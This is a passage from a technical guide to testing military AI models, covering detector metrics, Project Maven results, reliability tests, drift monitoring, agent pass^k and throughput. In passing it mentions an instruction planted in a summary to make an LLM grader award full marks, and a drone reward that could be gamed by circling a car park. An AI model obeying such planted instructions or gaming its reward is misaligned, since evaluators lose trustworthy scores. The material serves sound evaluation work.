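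The same ranking gives average precision, the standard summary for detectors. Suppose the footage contains five vehicles and the model draws eight boxes.

| Rank | Score | Correct? | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | Yes | 20 percent | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.94 | Yes | 40 percent | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | No | 40 percent | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.81 | Yes | 60 percent | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.72 | No | 60 percent | 0.60 |
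| 6 | 0.66 | No | 60 percent | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.58 | Yes | 80 percent | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.41 | No | 80 percent | 0.50 |

Testers add the precision at each correct box and divide by the number of real vehicles, so the vehicle the model never found counts as zero. The result is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.66. Many programs first smooth the precision values, which makes no difference in this case. To get mean average precision, testers repeat the calculation for each class of object, and often for several overlap minimums, and average the results. Two suppliers' figures are comparable only if both suppliers used the same test set and overlap minimums.

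Average precision is convenient for comparing models during development, but it covers every possible threshold, and the force will use only one. A second model might rank a wrong box first and five correct boxes next. Its average precision would be 0.71, only slightly better than the first model's 0.66. Yet it would find all five vehicles with only one false box, while the first model, at the agreed threshold of 0.5, finds four and draws three false boxes. Precision and recall at the fielded threshold are therefore more informative than average precision for setting a pass mark.

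None of these numbers measures how often a model's markings flicker in video. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven, says that the project's first algorithms in Somalia assessed each frame separately. An object might register in one frame and not in the next, so the markings flickered. The operators found this distracting, and the analysts soon stopped using the software. Suppose a truck is in view for 300 frames, or ten seconds. One model marks it for the first eight seconds and then loses it, while another misses every fifth frame. Both have a frame recall of 80 percent, but the second model's box disappears six times a second. Testers should also count how often the model loses and regains each vehicle.

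### Conditions, classes and costs

The detector's programme requires a recall of at least 85 percent and at most 20 false alerts an hour. The model in this table meets both requirements overall.

| Condition | Vehicles found | Recall | Flying time | False alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, desert | 570 of 600 | 95 percent | 60 hours | 6 |
| Clear, woodland | 264 of 300 | 88 percent | 30 hours | 18 |
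| Snow | 36 of 100 | 36 percent | 10 hours | 55 |
| All | 870 of 1,000 | 87 percent | 100 hours | 14.5 |

In snow, the model misses nearly two-thirds of the vehicles and overwhelms the analyst with false alerts, but the bottom row doesn't show this. The report should include every row, with the number of vehicles it is based on and a confidence interval.

An average over classes can hide poor performance on one of them. Suppose a test contains 900 cars and 100 tanks, and the model finds 855 of the cars (95 percent) and 40 of the tanks (40 percent). A supplier can truthfully quote either of two averages for recall. The micro-average pools all the objects, which gives 895 ÷ 1,000, or 89.5 percent. The macro-average gives each class equal weight, so it is the mean of 95 and 40 percent, or 67.5 percent.

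Testers also need to know which classes the model confuses. Turri, Dzombak and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* that people also struggle to tell some classes apart, whereas confusing things that look nothing alike may indicate a more serious flaw in the model. For a military user, though, the worst mistake may well be confusing things that look similar, such as an ambulance and an army truck. The guidebook notes that classes can form a hierarchy. A model that labels a tank as an armoured personnel carrier gets the type wrong but still recognises an armoured vehicle, and testers can score the two levels separately.

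How serious an error is also depends on the mission. Turri and colleagues describe an overhead detector that looks for military vehicles. In a short reconnaissance mission, false positives are the greater worry because they can overwhelm someone who has to decide quickly. In long-term surveillance, the user has more time to check alerts, and misses matter more.

F1 hides this difference because it treats precision and recall as equally important. According to the guidebook, decision makers in most real missions are not indifferent between models with the same F1, and some levels of precision or recall are unacceptable. Suppose model A has a recall of 90 percent and a precision of 65 percent, while model B has a recall of 65 percent and a precision of 90 percent. Both have an F1 of about 0.75. If 40 vehicles an hour cross the valley, A finds 36 of them and raises about 19 false alerts, which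 meets both pass marks. B raises about three false alerts but finds only 26 vehicles, so it fails on recall.

Testers can also compare the two models by weighing the harm from each type of error. A misses ten fewer vehicles an hour than B and raises between 16 and 17 more false alerts, so A is the better model if one miss does more harm than about 1.6 false alerts. Commanders may reasonably refuse to weigh a missed rocket launcher against false alerts. It is then simpler to limit false alerts to the number the analyst can handle and compare how many vehicles each model finds within that limit.

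Developers need to know how important precision and recall are to the user, relative to each other, before they start training. According to the guidebook, testers should verify that this balance is reflected in both the test metrics and the objective function, the quantity that training optimises. A developer who has trained for the wrong balance can partly correct it by moving the decision threshold, but may have to retrain the model to correct the rest.

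### Project Maven's published figures

The best-known public figures for a military detector date from 2024. Nordot, a news platform, relays Bloomberg's report that soldiers correctly identified a tank in various types of imagery 84 percent of the time, while Project Maven's AI did so about 60 percent of the time, or 30 percent in snow. The snow figure is the most useful because it is tied to a specific condition. "Correctly identified" probably means something close to recall, in which case the figures leave out false alarms, such as rocks that the model reported as tanks. Testers would need the soldiers' results on the same snowy images to find out whether snow reduces the model's performance more than people's.

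Earlier reports used equally loose terms. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that Maven was about 80 percent accurate a week into its first combat trials. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. The two accounts may concern different deployments, but both could be true of a single model. For example, a detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and makes 100 false reports has 80 percent recall and about 44 percent precision.

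*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, reports that models with a success rate of 70 percent in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. It also reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. A planner can use that rate to estimate that a search of 25 square kilometres would produce about 250 false detections. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many targets are there. If recall were 60 percent, precision would be 86 percent in an area with 100 vehicles per square kilometre and under 6 percent in an area with one per square kilometre.

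For current models, public claims are more favourable and less specific. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has produced computer-vision models for Maven. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among the project's achievements that the agency improved the accuracy of its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". A buyer would want to know which humans the models were compared with, on which objects and in what weather. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) reports that, by all accounts, the software platform built around these models has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. Its evidence from those exercises is that about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. That is a large saving of labour, but it doesn't show what share of the detections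 were correct.

Stories of single successes have the same limitation. *Point, click, destroy* reports that during one planned drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This shows that the model can be faster than a person on a clip that matters, but the team had a reason to pick that clip. A fair comparison would test both the model and the analyst on every clip in a set chosen beforehand.

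The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a heavy user of Maven, has tried to measure its models regularly. Brigadier General John Cogbill described the method in 2024, according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. Every 90 days, analysts confirm or correct the labels on objects that the software has identified as tanks, and the corps compares the results with a 2020 baseline. Cogbill gave the system a "C" and said the corps would welcome anything better. Regular measurement against a fixed baseline is good practice, but this check measures only precision, because analysts aren't shown the tanks that the software missed. They also see the model's answer before giving their own. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's detections in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Testers can address both problems by having analysts search a sample of raw imagery without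 the model's labels.

Even a correct detection may lead to a terrible result. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, who said that they were farm workers on their way home, lost an arm. The U.S. military rejected his claim of harm. Maven's detection would count as a true positive in a test of vehicle detection, because the vehicle was there. Shabibi also argues that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Detection scores could not settle that claim, because it concerns the results of strikes.

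### Numbers, groups and actions

Some models estimate a quantity, such as a truck's position, and testers score them by the size of their errors. If one model is 20 metres off for each of five trucks, and another is 5 metres off for four of them and 80 for the fifth, both have a mean absolute error of 20 metres. The root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error, is 20 metres for the first model and 36 for the second. The guidebook warns that machine-learning models often make extreme errors, especially on inputs far from the centre of the data used to build and test them, so a report should also list the largest errors.

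Other models group unlabeled data, such as radio signals from unknown transmitters. Testers can check whether signals in one group resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, but groups that pass this check may still be useless to the mission. If someone can identify the true transmitters of even a few signals, testers can count how many of those the model grouped wrongly.

The guidebook treats the reward, the score that training maximises, as the natural metric for reinforcement learning, because any better metric would also have made a better reward. This works only if the developer chose the reward well. Turri and colleagues note that Facebook used time on the platform and interactions with posts as stand-ins for social connection, and its algorithm learned to show people posts that upset or angered them. A drone that earns reward for each minute with a vehicle in view might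 learn to circle a car park. An independent test should therefore also score the mission's result, such as how many different vehicles the drone found.

### Summaries and plans

Language models now do part of Maven's work too. CSIS reports that they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Summaries and plans have no answer key, unlike multiple-choice knowledge tests.

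Testers can still check parts of a summary against facts. Suppose officers read ten patrol reports and, before seeing the model's summary, list 12 facts that it must contain. The summary makes 11 factual claims, of which nine are on the list and two have no support in the reports. Its recall is 9 ÷ 12, or 75 percent, and its precision is 9 ÷ 11, or 82 percent. The officers should also mark the facts that no summary may omit, such as the location of a minefield. Testers can similarly check the names of people and places in machine translations, since analysts often rely on these names to sort documents.

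Automatic scores that count shared words are cheaper and much less reliable. If a report says "The convoy did not cross the bridge" and a model's summary says "The convoy did cross the bridge", the summary would get a high score because every word in it appears in the report, even though the error might send a patrol to the wrong side of a river.

Testers need expert graders to judge qualities such as clarity and emphasis. Each grader should have written criteria and the source reports, and should not know whether a person or a model wrote the text. At least two should grade each item independently, so that testers can measure how much the graders agree. Raw agreement can mislead when bad summaries are rare, just as accuracy can when vehicles are rare. Suppose two officers grade 200 summaries. Both accept 160, both reject 10, and each rejects 15 that the other accepts. They agree on 170,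 or 85 percent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. Its formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Each officer accepts 87.5 percent of the summaries, so two people who accepted at random at that rate would agree 0.875² + 0.125² = 78.125 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78125) ÷ (1 − 0.78125), or about 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of chance. Of the 40 summaries that at least one officer rejected, both rejected only ten. The testers should rewrite the criteria before they use the grades to judge a model. Even high agreement would not guarantee correct grades, since two officers who skip the source reports can both accept a well-written summary that contains an invented grid reference.

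Grades are easier to interpret when the model is compared with a baseline. The natural baseline is the unit's current method, such as a summary that a staff officer writes in 40 minutes. Graders see both versions in random order and choose the better one. If they prefer the model's version in 58 of 100 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share is 48 to 67 percent. The interval includes 50 percent, so the test has not shown which is better.

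Plans also need a software check, because many of their faults are errors in arithmetic. The software can test whether each aircraft has enough fuel, whether the timings fit and whether a route enters a forbidden area. A plan that leaves an aircraft without enough fuel to return fails, even if it meets every other constraint and graders like its style. Experts can then judge the remaining plans, or testers can run them in a simulation against several enemy responses. A single simulated victory may depend heavily on luck or on the simulator's assumptions.

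Expert time is expensive, so developers often use a second language model as the grader. It can mark thousands of summaries overnight, but such graders tend to favour longer answers, text that resembles their own, and whichever answer comes first. Showing each pair of answers in both orders reveals the order bias. A grader from the same family as the model under test may also share its mistakes, such as misreading the same abbreviation. An instruction inside a summary to award full marks can manipulate the grader.

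Testers should compare the grader with experts on a sample of summaries, and measure its pass rate separately for those the experts accept and those they reject. Suppose the grader passes 95 percent of the summaries that experts accept and 30 percent of those they reject. If 80 percent of a model's summaries are good, the grader passes 0.80 × 95 + 0.20 × 30 = 82 percent. If only 70 percent of the next version's summaries are good, it passes 75.5 percent, so a drop of 10 points looks like a drop of 6.5. Testers can recover the true share of good summaries by subtracting 30 from the observed pass rate and dividing by 65, the difference between the grader's two pass rates. This correction works only while the grader's error rates stay the same. A new version of the model may make mistakes that the grader is worse at spotting, so testers need a new sample of expert grades for each version.

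## How to test reliability

Reliability engineering developed around machines that wear out or break. Elliott defines a whole system's reliability as the probability that it performs correctly during a specific time, which fits such machines well. If a pump fails on average once in 200 hours and is equally likely to fail at any moment, its chance of lasting a four-hour flight is e^(−4/200), or 98 percent.

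The definition doesn't fit a model well, because a model does not wear out and its failures depend on its inputs. A model may make no errors during an hour over a sunny desert but dozens during an hour over a snowfield. Time matters mainly because a longer flight produces more frames with more variety, and because the world changes while the model stays the same.

A duration alone therefore does not define a model's reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated set of operating conditions and documented evidence. The drone's test plan has all three. A flight fails if the software crashes or recall falls below 75 percent in any hour. The conditions are the listed weather and terrain, and the evidence comes from recorded four-hour flights.

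Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the question to a person. This is sensible, but if the test plan defines failure this way, a system that passed every question to a person would never fail. The plan should therefore also limit how often a system may do so.

Testers can examine a model's reliability with four tests, each of which changes something different.

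| Test | What changes between runs | Example | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Nothing | The same frame, 20 times | An alert appears in only some of the runs |
| Stability | A detail that should not matter | The same frame, slightly blurred | The model loses a truck |
| Consistency | The conditions of use | Desert, woodland, snow | Recall drops to 36 percent in snow |
| Endurance | How long the software has been running | The same clip in the first and fourth hours | The model finds fewer vehicles in the fourth |

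The consistency test uses the same table of results by condition as the performance test, but applies the pass mark to each row instead of the total.

A detector can give slightly different scores when it processes the same frame twice. Computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum can depend slightly on the order of its terms, and a processor that does many additions at once may not always do them in the same order. If a box scores 0.5001 in one run and 0.4999 in the next, and the alert threshold is 0.5, only the first run raises an alert. To measure repeatability, testers can run 1,000 frames 20 times each and count the frames on which the alerts differ. Large differences in the scores suggest a software fault, such as a dropped frame. This test cannot replace a test of performance, because a model that misses the same truck in all 20 runs is perfectly repeatable.

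Endurance testing mostly finds faults in the software around the model. A program that fails to release memory may run well for three hours and then start to drop frames. Testers can isolate the effect of running time by playing the same clip at the start and end of a four-hour run. If the detector finds 92 of the clip's 100 vehicles the first time and 85 the second, the scene cannot be the cause of the drop.

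### Demonstrating reliability without a failure

The simplest demonstration test is a fixed number of trials that the model passes only if none of them fails. If the model's true reliability is R, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. Testers choose n so that a model with only the minimum acceptable reliability would rarely get through, which means that Rⁿ must be no more than 1 − C, where C is the statistical confidence they want. Solving for n gives

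n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

rounded up to a whole number. Jose (2023), a writer on quality control, calls this the success run theorem.

| Reliability to show | Statistical confidence | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 22 |
| 95 percent | 90 percent | 45 |
| 95 percent | 95 percent | 59 |
| 99 percent | 95 percent | 299 |
| 99.9 percent | 95 percent | 2,995 |

The last figure also appears in the documentation for `reliability`, a Python library for these calculations. It is lower than the 3,800 vehicles needed to meet the same threshold with the Wilson interval, because that interval is approximate and has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

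For the drone, one trial is one four-hour flight. Showing with 90 percent confidence that the model has at least a 95 percent chance of a good flight takes 45 recorded flights, or 180 hours of video. The 90 percent means that a model whose true reliability is below 95 percent would pass this test less than 10 percent of the time, not that a model that passes has a 90 percent chance of being at least 95 percent reliable.

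A test that allows no failures can reject a good model. A model that succeeds on 99 percent of flights would pass the 45-flight test only 64 percent of the time. A 77-flight test that allows one failure is fairer to the supplier. It gives the buyer the same protection, and the 99 percent model passes it 82 percent of the time. A guide to demonstration testing from the standards body ASTM (2021) describes plans that set the sample size, test time and maximum number of failures once the requirement and confidence level are known.

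The programme must choose the test plan before testing starts. An article on the engineering site Accendo Reliability warns that the failure-free formula no longer applies after a single failure, and its author recalls a professor who called it evil to change the confidence level afterwards. Repeating the test until the model passes is just as bad. A model with a true reliability of exactly 95 percent has a 10 percent chance of passing the 45-flight test on one attempt, but a 27 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

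The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* likewise models failures by treating successive inputs as independent pass-or-fail trials. Consecutive video frames violate this assumption, as the earlier calculation with correlated clips showed, so 45 frames of one truck are closer to one trial than to 45.

The other assumption is that the trials are drawn from the conditions of use. Software engineers call the probability of meeting each input in service the operational profile, and *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) notes that conclusions from random tests depend on an accurate profile. Suppose a model is right on 99.9 percent of desert images and 80 percent of woodland images. If 70 percent of the images in service show desert and 30 percent show woodland, the model will be right on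 94 percent of them. But if all 299 test images show desert, it has a 74 percent chance of passing a test meant to show that it is right at least 99 percent of the time.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) described testing by operational profile as established practice for conventional software but still at an early stage for machine learning. Military use adds a difficulty because an opponent chooses some of the conditions that make up the profile. For example, enemy drivers who learn that a detector misses trucks under trees will use forest roads.

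### How errors add up

A model with a low error rate per image can still be very likely to make an error during a mission. If it is wrong on 1 percent of images, it makes an average of five errors in 500 images. If the errors are independent, its chance of making none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent.

The model would need an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 to have a 95 percent chance of giving 500 correct answers in a row. Demonstrating that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 29,200 independent images without a mistake. Few programmes can label that many, so it is usually better to define failure as something worse than a single wrong answer. The drone's plan, for example, tolerates missed vehicles as long as hourly recall stays at 75 percent or above.

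The calculation changes if errors cluster. Suppose a model is wrong on every image taken in snow and right on all others, and 1 percent of missions take place in snow. Its average error rate is still 1 percent, but it completes 99 percent of its 500-image missions without an error. Testers therefore need to report errors by mission as well as by image. Clustered errors may also be easier to manage, because a commander can ground the drone when it snows.

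Backup models are a common way to reduce errors, but they help less when they tend to fail on the same inputs as the main model. If two models each miss 10 percent of vehicles and their misses are independent, both will miss the same vehicle only 1 percent of the time. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so testers can't simply multiply such agents' failure rates. If both models miss exactly the same vehicles, the second adds nothing.

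### Changing the input in known ways

Stability tests often need no ground truth, so they take little work. In metamorphic testing, testers change an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, even if they do not know that output, then check whether the model's output changes to match.

| Change to the input | Expected effect on the output |
|---|---|
| Mirror a video frame | The boxes move to the mirrored positions |
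| Darken a frame by 5 percent | The boxes stay the same |
| Put two unrelated patrol reports in the opposite order | The summary contains the same facts |
| Convert the distances in a planning problem from miles to kilometres | The route stays the same |
| Give an aircraft more fuel | A plan that was possible remains possible |

Testers can use mirror images to find some of a detector's errors without labelling any frames. If they run the detector on 2,000 frames and their mirror images, and the boxes fail to match in 60 pairs, the model has made at least 60 errors, because at least one output in each of those pairs must be wrong. The true number may be much higher, because a truck missed in both versions still produces a match, and a model that never reports anything would pass the test perfectly.

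The expected relation must also be true. A model should still detect a truck after a small rotation of the image, but turning an aerial picture upside down reverses the shadows and may make a pit look like a mound. If an expert would change her answer too, the relation is wrong and the failed test is not evidence of a fault in the model.

Natural perturbations imitate image defects that a camera produces in service, such as blur from vibration, noise in dim light or blocks from video compression. Testers usually apply them to labelled images in increasing amounts. For example, recall might be 91 percent on clean images, 90 with one pixel of blur, 87 with two and 71 with three. If the drone's vibration causes up to two pixels of blur, recall would stay above the 85 percent mark, but a worn camera mount that causes three would push it well below. Someone therefore has to measure the blur on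 the real aircraft. Testers should also check a few frames blurred by real vibration, in case the simulated blur looks different.

The overall score can hide many changes. Suppose that, out of 1,000 vehicles, blur makes the model miss 30 it had found and find 20 it had missed. Recall falls by one percentage point, but the result has changed for 50 vehicles. McNemar's test uses only these changed cases. It divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum, which here gives 10² ÷ 50 = 2. That is below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5 percent level, so the fall in recall could be chance. If the counts were 40 and 10, the result would be 18, and the fall would almost certainly be real. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the same test to compare how many tasks an agent solves on every attempt under different settings.

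### Detecting drift and deciding when to retest

A model that passed its tests in June can fail in December with no change to its software, for example because snow has fallen or the enemy has new trucks. A Department of Defense page on testing AI calls for an iterative approach that continues after fielding, and the test team needs to plan this later testing before the model enters service.

The most direct way to detect drift is to keep measuring performance. Suppose the detector's recall was 90 percent when it entered service, and each month analysts search a sample of raw video that contains 200 independent vehicles. The standard error of each month's recall is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or 2.1 percentage points. A result below 83.6 percent, more than three standard errors low, would be very unlikely if recall were still 90 percent.

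That rule catches sudden drops but is slow to catch gradual ones. If monthly recall is 89, 88, 87, 86, 87 and 86 percent, no single result sets off the alarm. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the monthly shortfalls after subtracting a small allowance for chance from each, and resets to zero if the total becomes negative. With an allowance of one point a month, the running totals are 0, 1, 3, 6, 8 and 11. An alarm set at 10, or nearly five standard errors, goes off in the sixth month.

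Labeling takes time, so testers also monitor the inputs. Software can compare the brightness, terrain and other features of recent video with those of the test set. In the earlier results by condition, recall was 36 percent in snow and about 93 percent elsewhere. If the share of vehicles seen in snow rises from 10 to 40 percent, expected recall falls from 87 to 70 percent, and testers can calculate this before anyone labels a new frame. But this comparison can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. A new camouflage net, for example, alters only a few pixels in a few frames, so testers will discover that the model misses the hidden vehicles only if they look for them or learn about them from another source.

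The team should also retest the product when it changes. Pan and colleagues write that evidence from an old configuration may no longer be valid after a change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, so the team should document the change and retest the affected parts. For the drone, a retrained or newly compressed model needs the full set of tests. A new camera requires new perturbation tests and a fresh sample of labelled video, and a move to another region requires a consistency test there. After a drift alarm, the team should investigate before retesting, because the cause may be a dirty lens.

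A language model that runs on a supplier's servers can change without the user's knowledge. The contract should require the supplier to announce changes, and the unit can check for unannounced ones by running the same private set of questions every week. A sudden change in the answers is a reason to repeat the main tests even if the supplier reports no update.

### Repeated runs of language models and agents

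A language model produces text piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice of each piece, so it can summarise the same report well on one run and badly on the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely piece. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) still found differences between runs at zero, which it attributes to rounding in the arithmetic and to the way servers group requests and schedule calculations. If one word near the start differs, all the text after it can differ too.

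The effect is greater for an agent, which takes a series of actions through other software. If each of 20 steps has a 98 percent chance of success and the agent can't recover from a mistake, it completes the task 67 percent of the time. Yet many researchers report only an average success rate, too often from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026).

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k repeated runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds in 90 percent of independent runs has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, while its pass@8 is almost exactly 100 percent. Pass@k is useful when a person or program can recognise a good result and discard the rest, as with computer code that must pass a test. Pass^k is the relevant measure when every run takes effect, as when an agent orders ammunition.

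Testers can estimate pass^k for a task from n runs with c successes by dividing the number of ways to choose k of the c successful runs by the number of ways to choose k of all n runs. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and nine of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20 percent. Raising 0.9 to the eighth power would give 43 percent, but this method overestimates pass^k on average because a success rate measured on a few runs is uncertain. An estimate from ten runs of one task is very rough, so testers average over many tasks.

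The runs must also start from the same state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the formula is valid when earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. If the first run files a request for fuel and nobody deletes it, the work may already be done when the second run starts.

An average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k for a whole set of tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on each of 100 tasks, while another always succeeds on 90 of them and never on the other ten. Both average 90 percent, but pass^8 is 43 percent for the first agent and 90 percent for the second. A commander could use the second agent safely by not assigning it the ten tasks it fails.

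Real results show large differences between tasks too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. The researchers reset the databases before every attempt and checked afterwards that the agent had made the right changes and no others. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of its attempts, and it succeeded all 20 times on 47.5 percent of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have done so on only about 0.03 percent of them, so some tasks must have been much easier for it than others.

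Average success rates made other models look much more dependable than they were. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4 percent of attempts but succeeded every time on only 17.6 percent of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4 percent of tasks at least once but only 10.9 percent every time. Results also varied by type of task, with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeding in 69 percent of attempts at retail tasks but 8 percent at car insurance tasks. Li and colleagues also found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so a user might not have noticed the failure.

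*Bank-World* (2026) gives similar results for banking, from 25 tasks with eight attempts each. The figures below come from one of its settings.

| Model | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 percent | 0 percent |
| Opus | 68 percent | 24 percent |
| Grok | 80 percent | 4 percent |

Opus ranked last by the number of tasks solved at least once but first by the number solved every time. With only 25 tasks, the figures are imprecise, and the 95 percent interval for Opus's 24 percent runs from 11 to 43 percent.

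The best evidence on whether reliability is improving comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, ran each five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made software tools fail with a probability of 20 percent. Over those 24 months, the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on the general tasks. Most models handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to rewording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

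Rabanser and colleagues score each task's consistency of outcome as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04, but five failures also score 1. This deliberately separates consistency from ability, so a buyer needs to look at both. The study used one software setup for each set of tasks, and a different setup might have made the same models more or less reliable.

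Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between more tasks and more runs of each. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that the variance of the average success rate is

(τ² + v ÷ N) ÷ M

where M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs of each, τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and v is the average variance of a single run. Suppose τ² is 0.09 and v is 0.12. A budget of 800 runs gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points if testers spend it on 100 tasks with eight runs each, and 1.6 points on 800 tasks with one run each. More tasks therefore give a better average, but single runs cannot show which tasks the agent solves every time. Milletarì and Kundu add that extra attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, so 20 runs of every refund request would say little about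 how an agent handles fuel orders.

Reliability on longer tasks needs a separate test. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measures how pass^k falls as tasks get longer, because a 50 percent success rate on two-hour tasks could come from an agent that always solves the same half of them or from one that solves each task half the time.

Testers should set a minimum result for each measure before the runs, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. The paper keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one score, and calls for reports on how severe the errors were, how often the agent attempted prohibited actions, and how long it took to return to a safe state after a failure. For an agent that orders ammunition, a programme might require a pass^8 of at least 90 percent and no unauthorised orders in 299 independent trials. Having no unauthorised orders in those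 trials would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that they occur in less than about 1 percent of runs, so an agent that handles 1,000 requests a month could still place several unauthorised orders.

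## How to test throughput

Throughput is the number of inputs that a model processes per unit of time on specified hardware. A model can have high throughput and still be slow to answer each input (high latency), usually because the software groups inputs into batches. Batching raises throughput because the processor fetches the model's parameters from memory only once per batch and leaves fewer of its arithmetic units idle.

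Suppose the drone's computer takes 70 milliseconds (ms) to process one frame and 180 ms to process a batch of eight. It can then handle 14 frames a second one at a time, or 44 in batches. But if the drone's software sends only ten frames a second, the first frame in each batch waits 0.7 seconds for the other seven, and its result arrives after 0.88 seconds. Half of all results miss the programme's limit of half a second. Batches of four, at 110 ms each, would allow 36 frames a second, and the slowest result would take 0.41 seconds. NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors used for AI, describes a similar compromise for servers, in which they gather as many inputs as the latency limit allows and then process them together.

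### Why the average is not enough

Half of all answers arrive within the median latency, 95 percent within the 95th percentile and 99 percent within the 99th. Suppose that out of 1,000 frames, 940 take 70 ms, 40 take 200 ms and 20 take two seconds. The median is 70 ms, the 95th percentile is 200 ms and the 99th is two seconds. The model therefore fails a requirement to process 99 percent of frames within half a second, even though its average latency is only 114 ms.

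Slow answers often come one after another. If those 20 frames are consecutive, at ten frames a second they span two seconds of video, the programme's entire time limit for finding a vehicle. Many detectors also have to compare overlapping boxes before they report anything, so they may slow down at the worst moment, when a convoy comes into view.

Estimating the 99th percentile also requires a lot of data, because in a run of 100 frames it depends on the slowest one or two. As in the reliability tests, testers need 299 independent frames with no late answers to show with 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of answers arrive on time.

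### Running a load test

Testers first fix the hardware, power limit and input size, because each affects throughput. In the first round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark of AI speed, NVIDIA reported that one object detector processed 137 images a second on a 70-watt processor and 415 on a 280-watt one, about three times the throughput for four times the power. A supplier can also speed up a detector by shrinking the video. Reducing frames from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 leaves a ninth of the pixels to process, but it also reduces a truck from 24 pixels wide to eight.

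The first frames are usually slow because the software is still loading the model and preparing its calculations. Testers leave these frames out of the latency figures and report the start-up time separately, since the computer may have to restart in flight. They then raise the load in steps until latency exceeds the limit.

| Frames sent per second | Median latency | 99th percentile | Within half a second? |
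|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 ms | 95 ms | Yes |
| 10 | 71 ms | 120 ms | Yes |
| 12 | 76 ms | 230 ms | Yes |
| 13 | 90 ms | 450 ms | Yes |
| 14 | 310 ms | 1,900 ms | No |

The usable throughput here is 13 frames a second, three more than the drone needs. The test program must send frames on a fixed schedule, even if the model hasn't finished processing the earlier ones. If it waits for each result, no queue can form, and testers can't see the effects of an overload.

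Queues grow sooner when requests arrive at random, as they do when many analysts share one server. In the simplest queueing model, which also treats processing times as random, average latency is 1 ÷ (μ − λ), where μ is the number of requests the server can process per second and λ is the number that arrive. With μ = 100, the average is 20 ms at 50 requests a second, 100 ms at 90 and one second at 99. The 99th percentile is 4.6 times the average, so it stays within the half-second limit only up to about 90 requests a second. MLCommons, the engineering consortium that runs MLPerf, warns in *Benchmark Suite Results* that latency "always explodes as utilization peaks".

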